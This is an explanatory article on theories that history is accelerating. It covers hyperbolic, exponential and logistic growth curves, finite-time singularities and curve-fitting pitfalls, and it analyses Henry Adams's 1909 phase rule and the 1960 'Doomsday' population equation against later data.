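# Theories of accelerating history: what they predicted, how they fared, and the statistics behind them

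## What it means to say that history accelerates

Accelerating change is the claim that the pace of history, technology or growth increases over time. Most people have some impression of this. Since the American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify it in the 1900s, a smaller number of writers have fitted curves to world population, economic output, counts of inventions and lists of great events, and have concluded that history is speeding up toward a turning point, to which they often assign a date.

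In each of these theories, the author takes a quantity measured over time or a milestone list (a dated list of major events), fits a curve to it, and extends the curve to a date at which it does something special. The author then makes a claim about what will happen to people around that date. A reader can accept the data and the curve but reject the claim.

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins collected "mindsteps", his word for fundamental shifts in human thinking, and wrote an equation in which each gap between steps is a quarter of the one before. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* points out that Hawkins had five data points. The equation places steps near 30,600 BCE, 6100 BCE, 11 CE, 1543 and 1926. The next two fall in late 2021 and in 2045, and the infinitely many steps after those all come before the end of 2053, because gaps that shrink by a fixed ratio add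 up to a finite total. Growth curves that reach infinity in a finite time rest on the same arithmetic.

### Three growth equations

Let N be the size of something, say a population, and dN/dt the amount it gains per year. Three equations cover most of the theories. In each, a is a constant that sets the speed.

- **Exponential growth:** dN/dt = aN. The percentage growth rate is constant, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest.
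- **Hyperbolic growth:** dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k), with k a positive number. The percentage rate is aN^(1/k), so it rises with size. The usual argument for applying this to people is that a larger population contains more inventors, whose inventions then support a larger population.
- **Logistic growth:** dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M), where M is a ceiling. Growth starts out exponential, slows as N nears M, and traces an S-curve. The inflection point, where growth is fastest and begins to slow, comes at half the ceiling.

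The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, shows the difference most plainly. Take a population of 1 billion and choose a in each equation so that the first doubling lasts exactly a century. Set k to 1 for the hyperbola and the ceiling to 10 billion for the logistic curve. The populations then reach each size in these years:

| Population | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
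| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 billion | 200 | 150 | 221 |
| 8 billion | 300 | 175 | 442 |
| 16 billion | 400 | 187.5 | never |

Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays at 100 years. Under hyperbolic growth, it halves with each doubling, because the growth rate rises from 0.5 percent a year at 1 billion to 4 percent at 8 billion. Under logistic growth, it lengthens from 100 years to 121 and then 221, and the fourth doubling never happens because 16 billion is above the ceiling.

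In year 50 of the table, the exponential, hyperbolic and logistic populations are 1.41, 1.33 and 1.43 billion, a spread of about 7 percent. Historical population figures are too rough to tell the curves apart when they are this close. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), the best-known hyperbolic fit to world population, had a typical error of about 7 percent. By year 150 the hyperbola has reached 4 billion, against 2.83 billion for the exponential. The logistic curve, at 2.73 billion, is still within 4 percent of the exponential, even though it has a ceiling.

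Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes the logistic equation as an exponential term minus a term in N². With a plus instead of a minus, the solution grows exponentially at first and hyperbolically later. The curves start out alike because the squared term has little effect while N is small. Early data therefore contain little information about its size, or even its sign.

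### Why one curve reaches infinity and another does not

For the hyperbola with k = 1, the equation is dN/dt = aN². Yakovenko's derivation looks at the reciprocal, 1/N, whose rate of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt. Substituting aN² for dN/dt leaves

d(1/N)/dt = −a.

So 1/N falls at a constant speed and reaches zero after 1/(aN₀) years, where N₀ is the starting size. At that point N is infinite. In the example, a is 0.005 per billion people per year and N₀ is 1 billion, so the time is 1/(0.005 × 1) = 200 years, which is also the sum of the doubling times 100 + 50 + 25 and so on. The date when N becomes infinite, t₀, is the finite-time singularity, and the solution is N = K/(t₀ − t), with K = 1/a. The annual growth rate at any moment is one divided by the years remaining, so it is a third of a percent three centuries before t₀ and 1 percent a century before.

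The same steps applied to the exponential give d(ln N)/dt = a. The logarithm of N rises at a constant rate, so N grows without limit but is finite at every date.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, solve the general equation dx/dt = ax^b and find a finite blow-up date for every exponent b above 1, not only 2. In the notation used here, the solutions are N = K/(t₀ − t)^k for every positive k.

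Rising growth rates do not by themselves imply a singularity. Sandberg reports two equations, explored by the roboticist Hans Moravec, that show why. If X grows at the percentage rate 1 + ln X, it rises faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. If the rate is 1 + (ln X)², X reaches infinity at a finite date. The growth rate rises with X in both cases, and the two would be hard to tell apart in a noisy series covering a few doublings.

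To fit a curve to a list of milestones, writers usually invert the gap between successive events, so that a gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02 events a year, and then fit a hyperbola to the rate. Bellina and colleagues object to treating this as the same pattern as population growth, where the number of people itself follows a hyperbola. In a milestone list, the rate of events follows the hyperbola, while the running total grows only logarithmically, gaining the same number of events with each halving of the time left before the hyperbola reaches infinity.

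### Logarithmic scales and the log-log plot

A logarithmic scale spaces numbers by ratio, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. When N is plotted on a logarithmic axis against time on an ordinary one, exponential growth appears as a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upward and logistic growth levels off. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, plotted world population this way and found a strong upward bend until 1970. The bend rules out a single exponential for the whole period, but it does not show which faster curve, or which series of exponentials, produced it.

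To straighten the hyperbola takes a log-log plot, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and a special horizontal axis: the time remaining until t₀, which von Foerster and colleagues named "dooms-time". Since N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, it follows that

log N = log K − k log(t₀ − t),

a straight line with slope −k. The difficulty is that nobody can draw the horizontal axis without first choosing t₀, which is the number most readers want to learn from the graph.

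The plot can look straight even when the assumed singularity date is wrong. Suppose an analyst in the example puts the singularity in year 210 instead of 200. The slope between successive doublings, ignoring the minus sign, should be 1 throughout, but it comes out at 1.07, 1.14 and 1.29. Scattered data would hide a bend that slight. The analyst would draw a straight line through the points, estimate k at roughly 1.16, and see nothing wrong, because a larger exponent compensates for a later date.

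In real population data too, the fitted exponent depends on the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette found that a direct fit had many solutions whose errors differed by only a few percent, so they fixed the date in advance and tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. These dates gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and Yakovenko judged all three close enough to 1 to count as a simple hyperbola. When Johansen and Sornette let the date vary, the best fit moved to 2078 with an exponent near 1.9.

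Yakovenko prefers to plot 1/N against ordinary time. This doesn't require choosing t₀ in advance, because hyperbolic growth with k = 1 appears as a falling straight line that reaches zero at t₀. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) had already plotted reciprocals and found two straight lines with different slopes, a break that a single fitted curve would have smoothed over. The plot also makes it easy to see when a population stops growing hyperbolically, because its curve rises above the line.

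A straight line on a log-log plot is generally weak evidence of a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) studied the distribution of sizes among things like cities and earthquakes, where researchers also look for such lines. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with a known exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to the logarithms of a histogram gave values between about 1.2 and 1.5, depending on how they binned the points, while a better statistical method recovered 2.5. They warn against inferring a power law from a straight line alone. Their figures do not apply to curves in time, but their advice to check whether a curve fits at all, and then compare it with rivals, does.

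### A singularity in a formula and a forecast event

The word "singularity" has two main uses in this literature. A finite-time singularity is the date at which a fitted curve goes to infinity, a property of the formula. A technological singularity is a predicted event, usually the arrival of machine intelligence beyond human level, after which forecasters say prediction fails. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word into discussions of technology in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.

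Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in later writing. They include an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which no one can predict, a shift to a new form of organisation, and the inflection point of a logistic curve, when change stops speeding up. Only one of the nine, infinite progress in finite time, corresponds to the mathematical sense, and Sandberg finds that few people, if any, think it plausible. A forecast of superhuman machines can therefore come true without hyperbolic growth, and the objection that nothing real becomes infinite does not refute it. Likewise, a close hyperbolic fit to population data gives no information about machines.

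Bellina and colleagues show that, even mathematically, the infinity depends on treating time as continuous and disappears when growth happens in steps. If the hyperbolic population in the example adds its growth once a year, it reaches a little over 50 billion in year 200, when the smooth curve is infinite, and stays finite in every later year.

Researchers disagree about what the blow-up date means. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime, as a diverging quantity in physics can signal a phase transition. Sandberg similarly argues that a growth model that blows up has probably reached the limits of where it applies, though it may still describe the earlier period well. Bellina and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that a limiting factor, such as scarce land or falling fertility, would cause the change, and that models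 without one cannot be used to predict when it will come. The population record supports the sceptics on timing. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, but by their own account the growth rate had peaked in 1970. They treat the gap of some eighty years as a rounding of the curve, since it is about 4 percent of the period they studied. For anyone planning around the date, it would still have been a large error.

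### Four tests

Four tests are enough to score a theory of this kind, and they apply just as strictly to a forecast that growth will explode as to one that it will level off.

A prediction can be checked only if it gives a date and an event that observers could agree had failed to happen. Hawkins's equation predicts a mindstep in late 2021. A sympathetic reader could match it to the release of ChatGPT a year later, but others could find no match. "A change of regime" is just as vague. Bellina and colleagues mention a fit that placed a singularity in output per person in 2005, three years before the financial crisis, and they regard the near-match as essentially coincidence.

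**Did later data follow the curve?** An in-sample fit measures how closely a curve matches the data used to choose it. An out-of-sample test checks the curve against other data, especially data that arrived afterwards. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) call these two tasks backcasting and forecasting. They warn that success at one does not transfer to the other, because the data a forecaster lacks all lie in the future and are not a random sample of the whole. The problem is especially severe for S-curves, because points from before the inflection reveal almost nothing about the ceiling. To tell candidate curves apart, the later data must also reach a period in which the curves differ. In the example, fifty years of data that matched the hyperbola would have matched the other two curves nearly as well.

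Clauset and colleagues end their procedure by comparing the fitted curve with rival curves, after estimating the parameters and checking the fit. Fitting better than a plain exponential is only weak evidence for a theory if the data could also come from a series of exponentials with different rates, or from the early part of an S-curve. The comparison must allow for the number of adjustable constants, since a curve with more of them will nearly always pass closer to the points.

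The psychologists Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit means little until the reader knows which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude them, and how likely they were to begin with. Hawkins fitted three adjustable numbers (a starting date, a scale and a ratio) to five dates that he had selected himself, so a good fit was close to guaranteed. Milestone lists in general face this problem, because people remember recent events in finer detail and list more of them, so the gaps shrink toward the present whether or not history sped up. The choice of curve can also be biased. Sandberg notes that people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try models that have one. The practical check is to run the same procedure on a list that someone else compiled, or on data cut off a century earlier,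 and see whether the predicted date moves.

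## Henry Adams and the phases of history, 1904 to 1910

Henry Adams (1838–1918), the grandson and great-grandson of American presidents, made his name as a political historian. According to Hatch in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, by the 1890s he had tried to measure historical movement by great men and then by economics, and had begun to look for a physical measure. At the Paris Exposition of 1900 he spent hours sitting in front of the electric dynamos, and he wrote to a friend that anyone who lived to 1930 would wish he hadn't. Over the next decade he worked out two theories of acceleration, one based on coal and the other on chemistry.

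### Coal and the ten-year doubling

The chapter "A Law of Acceleration", dated 1904, comes near the end of Adams's autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. In a passage quoted in Allen's *The Big Change* (1952), Adams reckoned that the world's coal output, measured as useful power, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He estimated that engines in 1900 got three or four times as much work out of each ton as engines in 1840. On these figures, useful power rose 64-fold, so tonnage would have risen 16- to 21-fold, doubling about every 14 years. He checked the ten-year rate against the power of ocean steamers. Starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving every ten years, he got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

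A fixed doubling time means exponential growth at a constant rate, so Adams's coal figures showed no acceleration. The acceleration came from his assumptions about the centuries before 1820, for which he had no figures. There, he wrote, "theory may assume what it likes", and he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for 1400 to 1800. Growth in his scheme therefore jumps from 1.4 or 2.8 percent a year to 7 percent. Progress probably was slower before 1800, but Adams guessed the size of the jump.

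He also proposed a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. A force of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Because the logarithm doubles every century, the force grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, as in the milder of Moravec's two equations. The 1904 law therefore has no end date. Adams said the theory would "verify or disprove itself within thirty years" (quoted in Young 2001, *Henry Adams*). He also expected every American who lived to the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power.

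If the world's useful power had doubled every ten years through the twentieth century, it would have grown by a factor of 1,024. World energy use rose only about tenfold, and better engines could not have made up the remaining factor of a hundred.

### "Phase" borrowed from chemistry

Adams set out the other theory in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919), a posthumous volume edited by his brother Brooks. He took the word "phase" from the physicist Willard Gibbs. In chemistry, ice, water and steam are three phases of one substance, and Gibbs's rule gives the number of conditions an experimenter can vary without losing a phase. With C chemical components and P phases, the number is C − P + 2. For water alone with all three phases present, it is zero, so they coexist at only one temperature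 and pressure.

The phase rule has no time variable, and Adams conceded that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History". He turned to chemistry for the idea of sudden change. Hatch explains that Adams took the rule to mean that a substance passes directly from one phase to the next, with no indeterminate state between. Adams treated human thought as such a substance, with three variables. He replaced pressure with attraction and temperature with acceleration, and kept volume. He never gave any of these variables a value or used them to calculate his dates.

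To place the boundaries, he looked for changes in the direction of thought, not its speed. He thought nobody disputed the change between 1500 and 1700, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and he dated it to 1600. He grouped everything earlier into a single Religious Phase. He admitted that most historians would also see a break around the year 500, when Christianity and then Islam replaced many gods with one, but he decided that monotheism had merely concentrated an old idea. Theodore Modis's list of milestones, nearly a century later, depends on similar choices about what counts as an event.

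Before settling on his law, Adams considered modeling human thought on the comet of 1843, which fell toward the sun, swung round it and flew back out. The model failed because, by his estimate, the power of society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, far faster than a comet accelerates. The comet model, the only one of his that ended in a slowdown, implied that mankind had already passed the equivalent of the comet's closest point to the sun and would slow noticeably within about fifty years.

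In its place he imagined nature as an enormous dynamo drawing thought toward it by "the usual electric law of squares". He took this to mean that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before, as in the series 6, 36, 1296. Young calls the origin of the square root something of a mystery and suspects it came from Gibbs's work, but Adams himself explained it by the electrical law, which he misread. Under an inverse-square law, halving the distance multiplies the force by four, whatever the force was before, rather than squaring it.

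### The arithmetic

Adams then applied the squares to time:

1. The Mechanical Phase runs from 1600 to 1900 and lasts 300 years.
2. The Religious Phase before it lasts 300 squared, or 90,000 years.
3. The Electric Phase after it lasts the square root of 300. The root is 17.3, which Adams put at about 17½, and it brings him to 1917.
4. The Ethereal Phase lasts the square root of 17½, or about four years, and brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

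Squaring the speed does not make each phase last the square root of the previous one's duration. If every phase covers the same ground, then a Mechanical Phase 300 times shorter than the Religious one moved 300 times faster. Squaring that increase makes the Electric Phase 90,000 times faster than the Mechanical, so it would have lasted about 29 hours.

Adams allowed that a physicist might extend the Mechanical Phase by fifty or a hundred years. With a hundred, he wrote, the Ethereal Phase would last until about 2025. His method does give phases of 400, 20 and 4.5 years, ending in 2024. He called the difference to the last term "negligible". The Ethereal Phase grows by only a few months, but its end date moves by 103 years. The table repeats the calculation for other dates that he mentioned or could reasonably have chosen.

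| Mechanical Phase | Religious Phase (years) | Electric (years) | Ethereal (years) | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 72,900 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1700–1900 | 40,000 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 1918 |
| 1600–1900 | 90,000 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 1500–1900 | 160,000 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 1924 |
| 1600–1950 | 122,500 | 18.7 | 4.3 | 1973 |
| 1600–2000 | 160,000 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 2024 |

The first row uses 1870, a date Adams took seriously. He wrote that the mechanical view of the universe might have reached its highest authority around then, when the dynamo came into use. If so, thought would have reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

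Moving the start of the Mechanical Phase by a century either way shifts the predicted date by about three years, while moving its end shifts the date almost year for year. In practice, the forecast puts the limit of thought some 18 to 25 years after whatever closing date the forecaster chooses for that phase.

Adams could have checked his rule in 1909 by extending it further back in time. It gave 90,000 years for the phase of human thought, which he considered tolerable because few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000. But he also believed in an earlier phase of animal instinct, and the same rule makes that phase last 90,000 squared, or 8.1 billion, years, which is longer than the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years.

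### The square root of a year

A more basic fault is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years equals 30 decades, and the square root of 30 decades is 5.5 decades, or 55 years. There is no historical reason to measure thought by the Earth's orbit, yet the choice of unit determines every date. The Mechanical Phase in this table is always 1600 to 1900.

| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
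|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Millennia | 90 years | 548 years | 740 years | 3188 |

If the same 300 years are measured in millennia, the same rule makes each phase longer than the one before it, so history slows down. This happens because the square root of a number below 1 is larger than the number.

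A repair is possible. Write the rule as

next phase = √(c × present phase),

where c is a fixed length of time. The units now balance, and Adams's version turns out to be the case in which c is one year. He never argued for that value. To estimate c he needed the lengths of two successive phases, and he had only one, since he had calculated the 90,000 years from the rule itself. Suppose he had accepted the break at the year 500 that he thought most historians would recognise. The phase before the Mechanical would then have lasted 1,100 years, c would be 82 years, and the limit of thought would fall around 2170.

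Under the repaired rule, Adams's law has no finite-time singularity. Repeated square roots of 300 run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Every phase therefore lasts longer than a year, and an infinite series of them would take infinite time, whereas Hawkins's shrinking gaps add up to a finite total. Thought ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped the series there. His own scale of substances continues from the ether to "space" and "hyper-space", and giving each of these a phase would have extended the series to the end of 1924.

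### What the limit of thought meant

The ether was the invisible medium that many nineteenth-century physicists believed filled space and carried light. Adams said that thinking in terms of ether would mean thinking in terms of thought itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics, "a stage often reached by individuals". For society as a whole, he suggested that the current of thought might subside into mere consciousness and an indefinitely long stationary period, such as the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Alternatively, people might go on to control "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with consequences as surprising as water turning to vapour.

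Adams's forecast allowed for both stagnation and limitless power, so it excluded very little. He weakened it further by remarking that the change "might mean little or much", and that society had passed through earlier phases without quite realising it. He gave a date but did not describe an event specific enough for observers to agree that it had failed to happen. Someone looking for a match in 1921 could have cited general relativity, a theory of gravity in difficult mathematics that astronomers had supported with observations of an eclipse in 1919. But relativity was also the reason most physicists were giving up the ether, the one concrete thing in the forecast and the source of the final phase's name, just as that phase was supposed to begin.

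Brooks Adams, introducing the essay in 1919, showed how easily a believer could match the forecast to events. He connected 1917 with America's entry into the First World War, although Henry's date marked the passage from electric to ethereal thought and had nothing to do with a war. For 1921 he expected something like social collapse, and cited the peace talks, the bankers and the emancipation of women as symptoms. He also wrote that, whether or not Henry was right about the time, the conclusion was sooner or later "a certainty", so a missed date would not count against the forecast.

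### How seriously Adams and his readers took the dates

Henry Adams hedged much more than his brother Brooks. He presented the exercise as done "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left the real formula to physicists, who were to assign new values if the first ones failed. He added only "It may well be!" to the year 1921. Brooks recalled that Henry loved to startle guests with paradoxes but was "intensely serious" about his philosophy of history.

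Young reports that the *American Historical Review* rejected the essay. He considers much of it obvious nonsense if read literally, and thinks it silly to date huge historical changes so exactly. He still finds it plausible that the phases of history are getting shorter, and thinks Adams was right to ask whether people can understand rapid change well enough to control it. Hatch reads the essay as a metaphor that failed, because the scientific apparatus hides the metaphor and leaves readers thinking that Adams simply abused science. That may explain the essay's tone, but it doesn't explain why Adams worked out a square root to a fraction of a year.

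In 1910 Adams sent historians *A Letter to American Teachers of History*, in which he argued that society, like any physical system, must run down as its usable energy dissipates. He gave humans and animals twenty million years of decline, though a year earlier he had placed the limit of thought in 1921. He told friends that the *Letter* was partly a joke. Young doubts this, and finds it hard to see any of the late scientific papers as only a joke. The two time scales suggest that Adams had no settled belief in either.

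The philosopher William James, an old friend of Adams, objected to his whole method. After reading the *Education*, he told Adams that fixing a curve by points works only for "what is done and over". In 1909 he repeated the objection in print, describing an unnamed friend who wanted to define two epochs accurately, calculate the change between them and extend the line to any future date. James thought real development produces novelties that no such line contains. His objection would rule out every extrapolation, including good ones. A narrower objection is that Adams had measured one interval and extended it with a rule he had not tested on any other.

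## The population "doomsday" equation of 1960

Half a century after Adams's essay, three researchers at the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* on 4 November 1960. According to the subtitle, human population on that date "will approach infinity if it grows as it has grown" over the past two thousand years. The forecast came with a mechanism, an equation, 24 data points and a margin of error.

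The lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked with him in the department of electrical engineering. Their predicted date has now passed, and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the world population at about 8.3 billion. The equation gives a population for every year before 2026, so for 66 years anyone could check it against the count.

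### Cooperation and the growth rate

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" starts from the growth rate per person, births minus deaths, which it calls "productivity" and writes as a. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, produces the logistic curve, which had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

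Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. They used the language of game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation. Creatures that cannot coordinate compete in something close to a zero-sum game, where one gains what another loses. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and in the limiting case the whole population plays as a single person against nature. A larger coalition should protect its members better, so the growth rate should rise with numbers. The authors pointed to the growth of cities and mass communication, and proposed "tentatively" that

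a = a₀N^(1/k).

Multiplying by N gives the hyperbolic equation, dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k). Just as 1/N falls at a constant speed when k is 1, N^(−1/k) falls here at the constant speed a₀/k, which gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

The authors named t₀ "doomsday".

The argument has two weaknesses. The authors described *a* as a "weak function" of *N*, but they later estimated *k* at almost exactly 1, which makes the growth rate almost proportional to the population. They also applied the coalition idea to the world as a whole, to avoid the distortions of migration, but before 1492 the people of the Americas could not have cooperated with those of Europe and Asia.

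The third matters most for what happened later. The paper treated *a* as a reflection, "in a sense", of the standard of living. That works while better living conditions mainly keep more children alive. It fails if people who live better decide to have fewer children, and the equation has no term for that. The economist Michael Kremer later gave the population argument an economic form.

### Twenty-four estimates and three fitted numbers

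The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They took them from encyclopedias, almanacs, the League of Nations, the United Nations and a few demographers, and dropped any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible:

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
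- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The day and month were a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the error of five and a half years rules out such precision. The decimal in the predicted year does fall in mid-November, by chance or by design, but the margin of error covers about 4,000 days. The margin also assumes that the hyperbola is the right curve, so it measures only the scatter of the points around it.

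Two other numbers in the paper do not follow from its own equations. Equation 8 gives the time a population needs to multiply by p as (1 − p^(−1/k)) × (t₀ − t). For a doubling with k = 0.990, the factor in brackets is 0.50. The paper gives 0.445, which would require k to be about 1.18, far outside its margin of error. In 1960 the printed factor gives a doubling time of 30 years and the correct one gives 34. The population actually took nearly 40 years to double. The paper also gives a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², which is k divided by K. This division leaves out an exponent in the paper's formula for K, and including it gives 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects the doomsday date, because the paper fits the date directly.

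The ancient data are a more serious problem. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for the year 1. Its typical error across the 24 data points was about 7 percent, so no single point could miss by much more than a third, and the estimate used for the time of Christ must have been below roughly 150 million. Yakovenko's curve, fitted to modern estimates, gives about 190 million for that year. For the year 1000, his curve gives 340 million, while the 1960 formula gives 190 million. The long smooth hyperbola since antiquity therefore depended on early figures that later researchers raised substantially.

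The formula fits worse further back in time. It gives 16 million people for 10,000 BCE, against 4.5 million in the data Yakovenko used. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended it for fun to a million years ago, when it gives 200,000 people, and to a population of one, an "Adam" who would have lived 200 billion years ago. They noted that this was many times the age of the universe, and that the assumption that people communicate must lose its meaning at some point in the past.

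They had no such reservations about the future. They wrote that they needed to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation, which is correct in calendar years. But under their formula, the population doubles about five times in the first 1,960 years and infinitely many times in the last 67.

### Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon

To show how dependable the curve was, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper said that this took "only simple calculations" but did not print them.

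The claim is easy to test if k is set to 1, because two population figures then fix the straight line of 1/N. Suppose Charlemagne, in 800, had the formula's own values of 95 million for the year 1 and 157 million for 800. His line would reach zero, the doomsday date, around 2040. If his figure for 800 were 10 percent too high, the date would move to about 1790, and if it were 10 percent too low, to about 2470. To get within 300 years, he would have needed to know the world's population to better than 10 percent, at a time when nobody in Europe knew the population of China or that Peru was inhabited.

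Yakovenko's refit is a better test of what Elizabeth could have predicted, because he fitted one equation to modern estimates from before 1700. That equation has its singularity in the year 3130. It adds an exponential term to the hyperbolic one, so it is not quite the equation the 1960 paper would have had her use. A plain hyperbola through his curve's values for 1000 and 1600 reaches infinity around 2660. Either way, she would have been wrong by at least six centuries.

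Napoleon would have come closest. Yakovenko's curves give 595 million people for 1700 and 935 million for 1800, and a line through those two points leads to 1975, about 50 years early. But he would have had no reason to ignore everything before 1700. Using the years 1 and 1800, he would have got about 2260.

The story in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" works because the paper assumes that each ruler's evidence lay close to a curve fitted with 1950s data. The formula's first real out-of-sample test began in 1960.

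### The curve against the count

The table sets the formula, calculated from the fitted constants, beside current United Nations estimates. Populations are in billions.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Actual population compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 1% below |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
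| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 | 91% below |

For more than thirty years, then, the world had more people than the doomsday formula predicted. Writers noticed this. *Papers on World Population*, a list kept by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, includes James Serrin's "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" (*Science*, 1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The formula gives 4.7 billion for 1987, when the world had about 5 billion.

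The formula's estimate overtook the actual population in 1994 or 1995. Moffett (1994) put the population at about 5.6 billion, and the formula gives 5.64 billion for that year. The historian Alan MacEachern, also quoted by Gibbs, says the formula lost its accuracy around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2010 its estimate was nearly four billion people too high.

Comparing population totals hid the formula's failure for about twenty years. Under the formula, the annual growth rate should have risen continuously, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 1.9 in 1975 and 2.5 in 1987. Actual growth was faster at first, at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, but it peaked in that decade, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. By the late 1970s it had fallen below the formula's rate. When Umpleby reported that the world was ahead of schedule, growth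 had been slowing for about two decades, and the formula's rate was about a third higher than the actual one. The total stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s because of the extra people from the 1960s boom.

A theory of accelerating growth makes a prediction about the growth rate. The end of hyperbolic growth was visible by 1980 in a plot of that rate, but not until the late 1990s in a plot of total population.

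The formula would have failed even if nobody had wanted a smaller family. It requires population growth of 4 percent a year by 2002, about as fast as any national population has grown from births alone, and 53 percent a year by 2025. Severe crowding would have come very late. With 96 billion people in 2025, the Earth's land would have held about 1,800 people per square mile, fewer than Bangladesh has today. The formula reaches one person per square yard only nine hours before doomsday.

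The pattern ended because births fell. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. Shendruk gives the present birth rate as roughly half that of 1960. According to the 1960 paper, stopping growth would require people to cut the birth rate "to about half its present value", or to slightly more than two children per family. People have done so, but the population is still growing by a little under 1 percent a year, because they also live longer and because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The paper cited urbanisation and mass communication as causes of faster growth, but families in cities, with schools and access to contraception, turned out to have fewer children.

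### A warning, a joke or a forecast

Science News stated the doomsday date without qualification in its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth.

The end of the paper supports the second reading. The paper sided with the optimists about food, arguing that technology had fed everyone for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. Famine would therefore not stop the growth, and people would have to stop it themselves before they were "squeezed to death". The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It listed existing proposals, including legislation and heavy taxes on families with more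 than two children, and added that others had suggested space travel, though the travellers could unfortunately have no re-entry permits.

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, and the authors replied in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection usually means a calculation of what follows if a pattern continues, and a forecast means a claim about what will happen. The "if" in the paper's subtitle makes it a projection, and on that reading the record since 1960 cannot refute it. But the authors also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and offered the long fit as evidence that the pattern had survived several technological revolutions. Those statements are forecasts, and the record does refute them.

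Von Foerster's private papers clarify his intentions only a little. According to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, he and his co-authors originally had humanity "choke" to death, then changed the word to "squeezed". Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in print without ever admitting to a performance. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to publish, he wrote a withering reply, learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and rushed to revise his answer. He never wrote about human population again.

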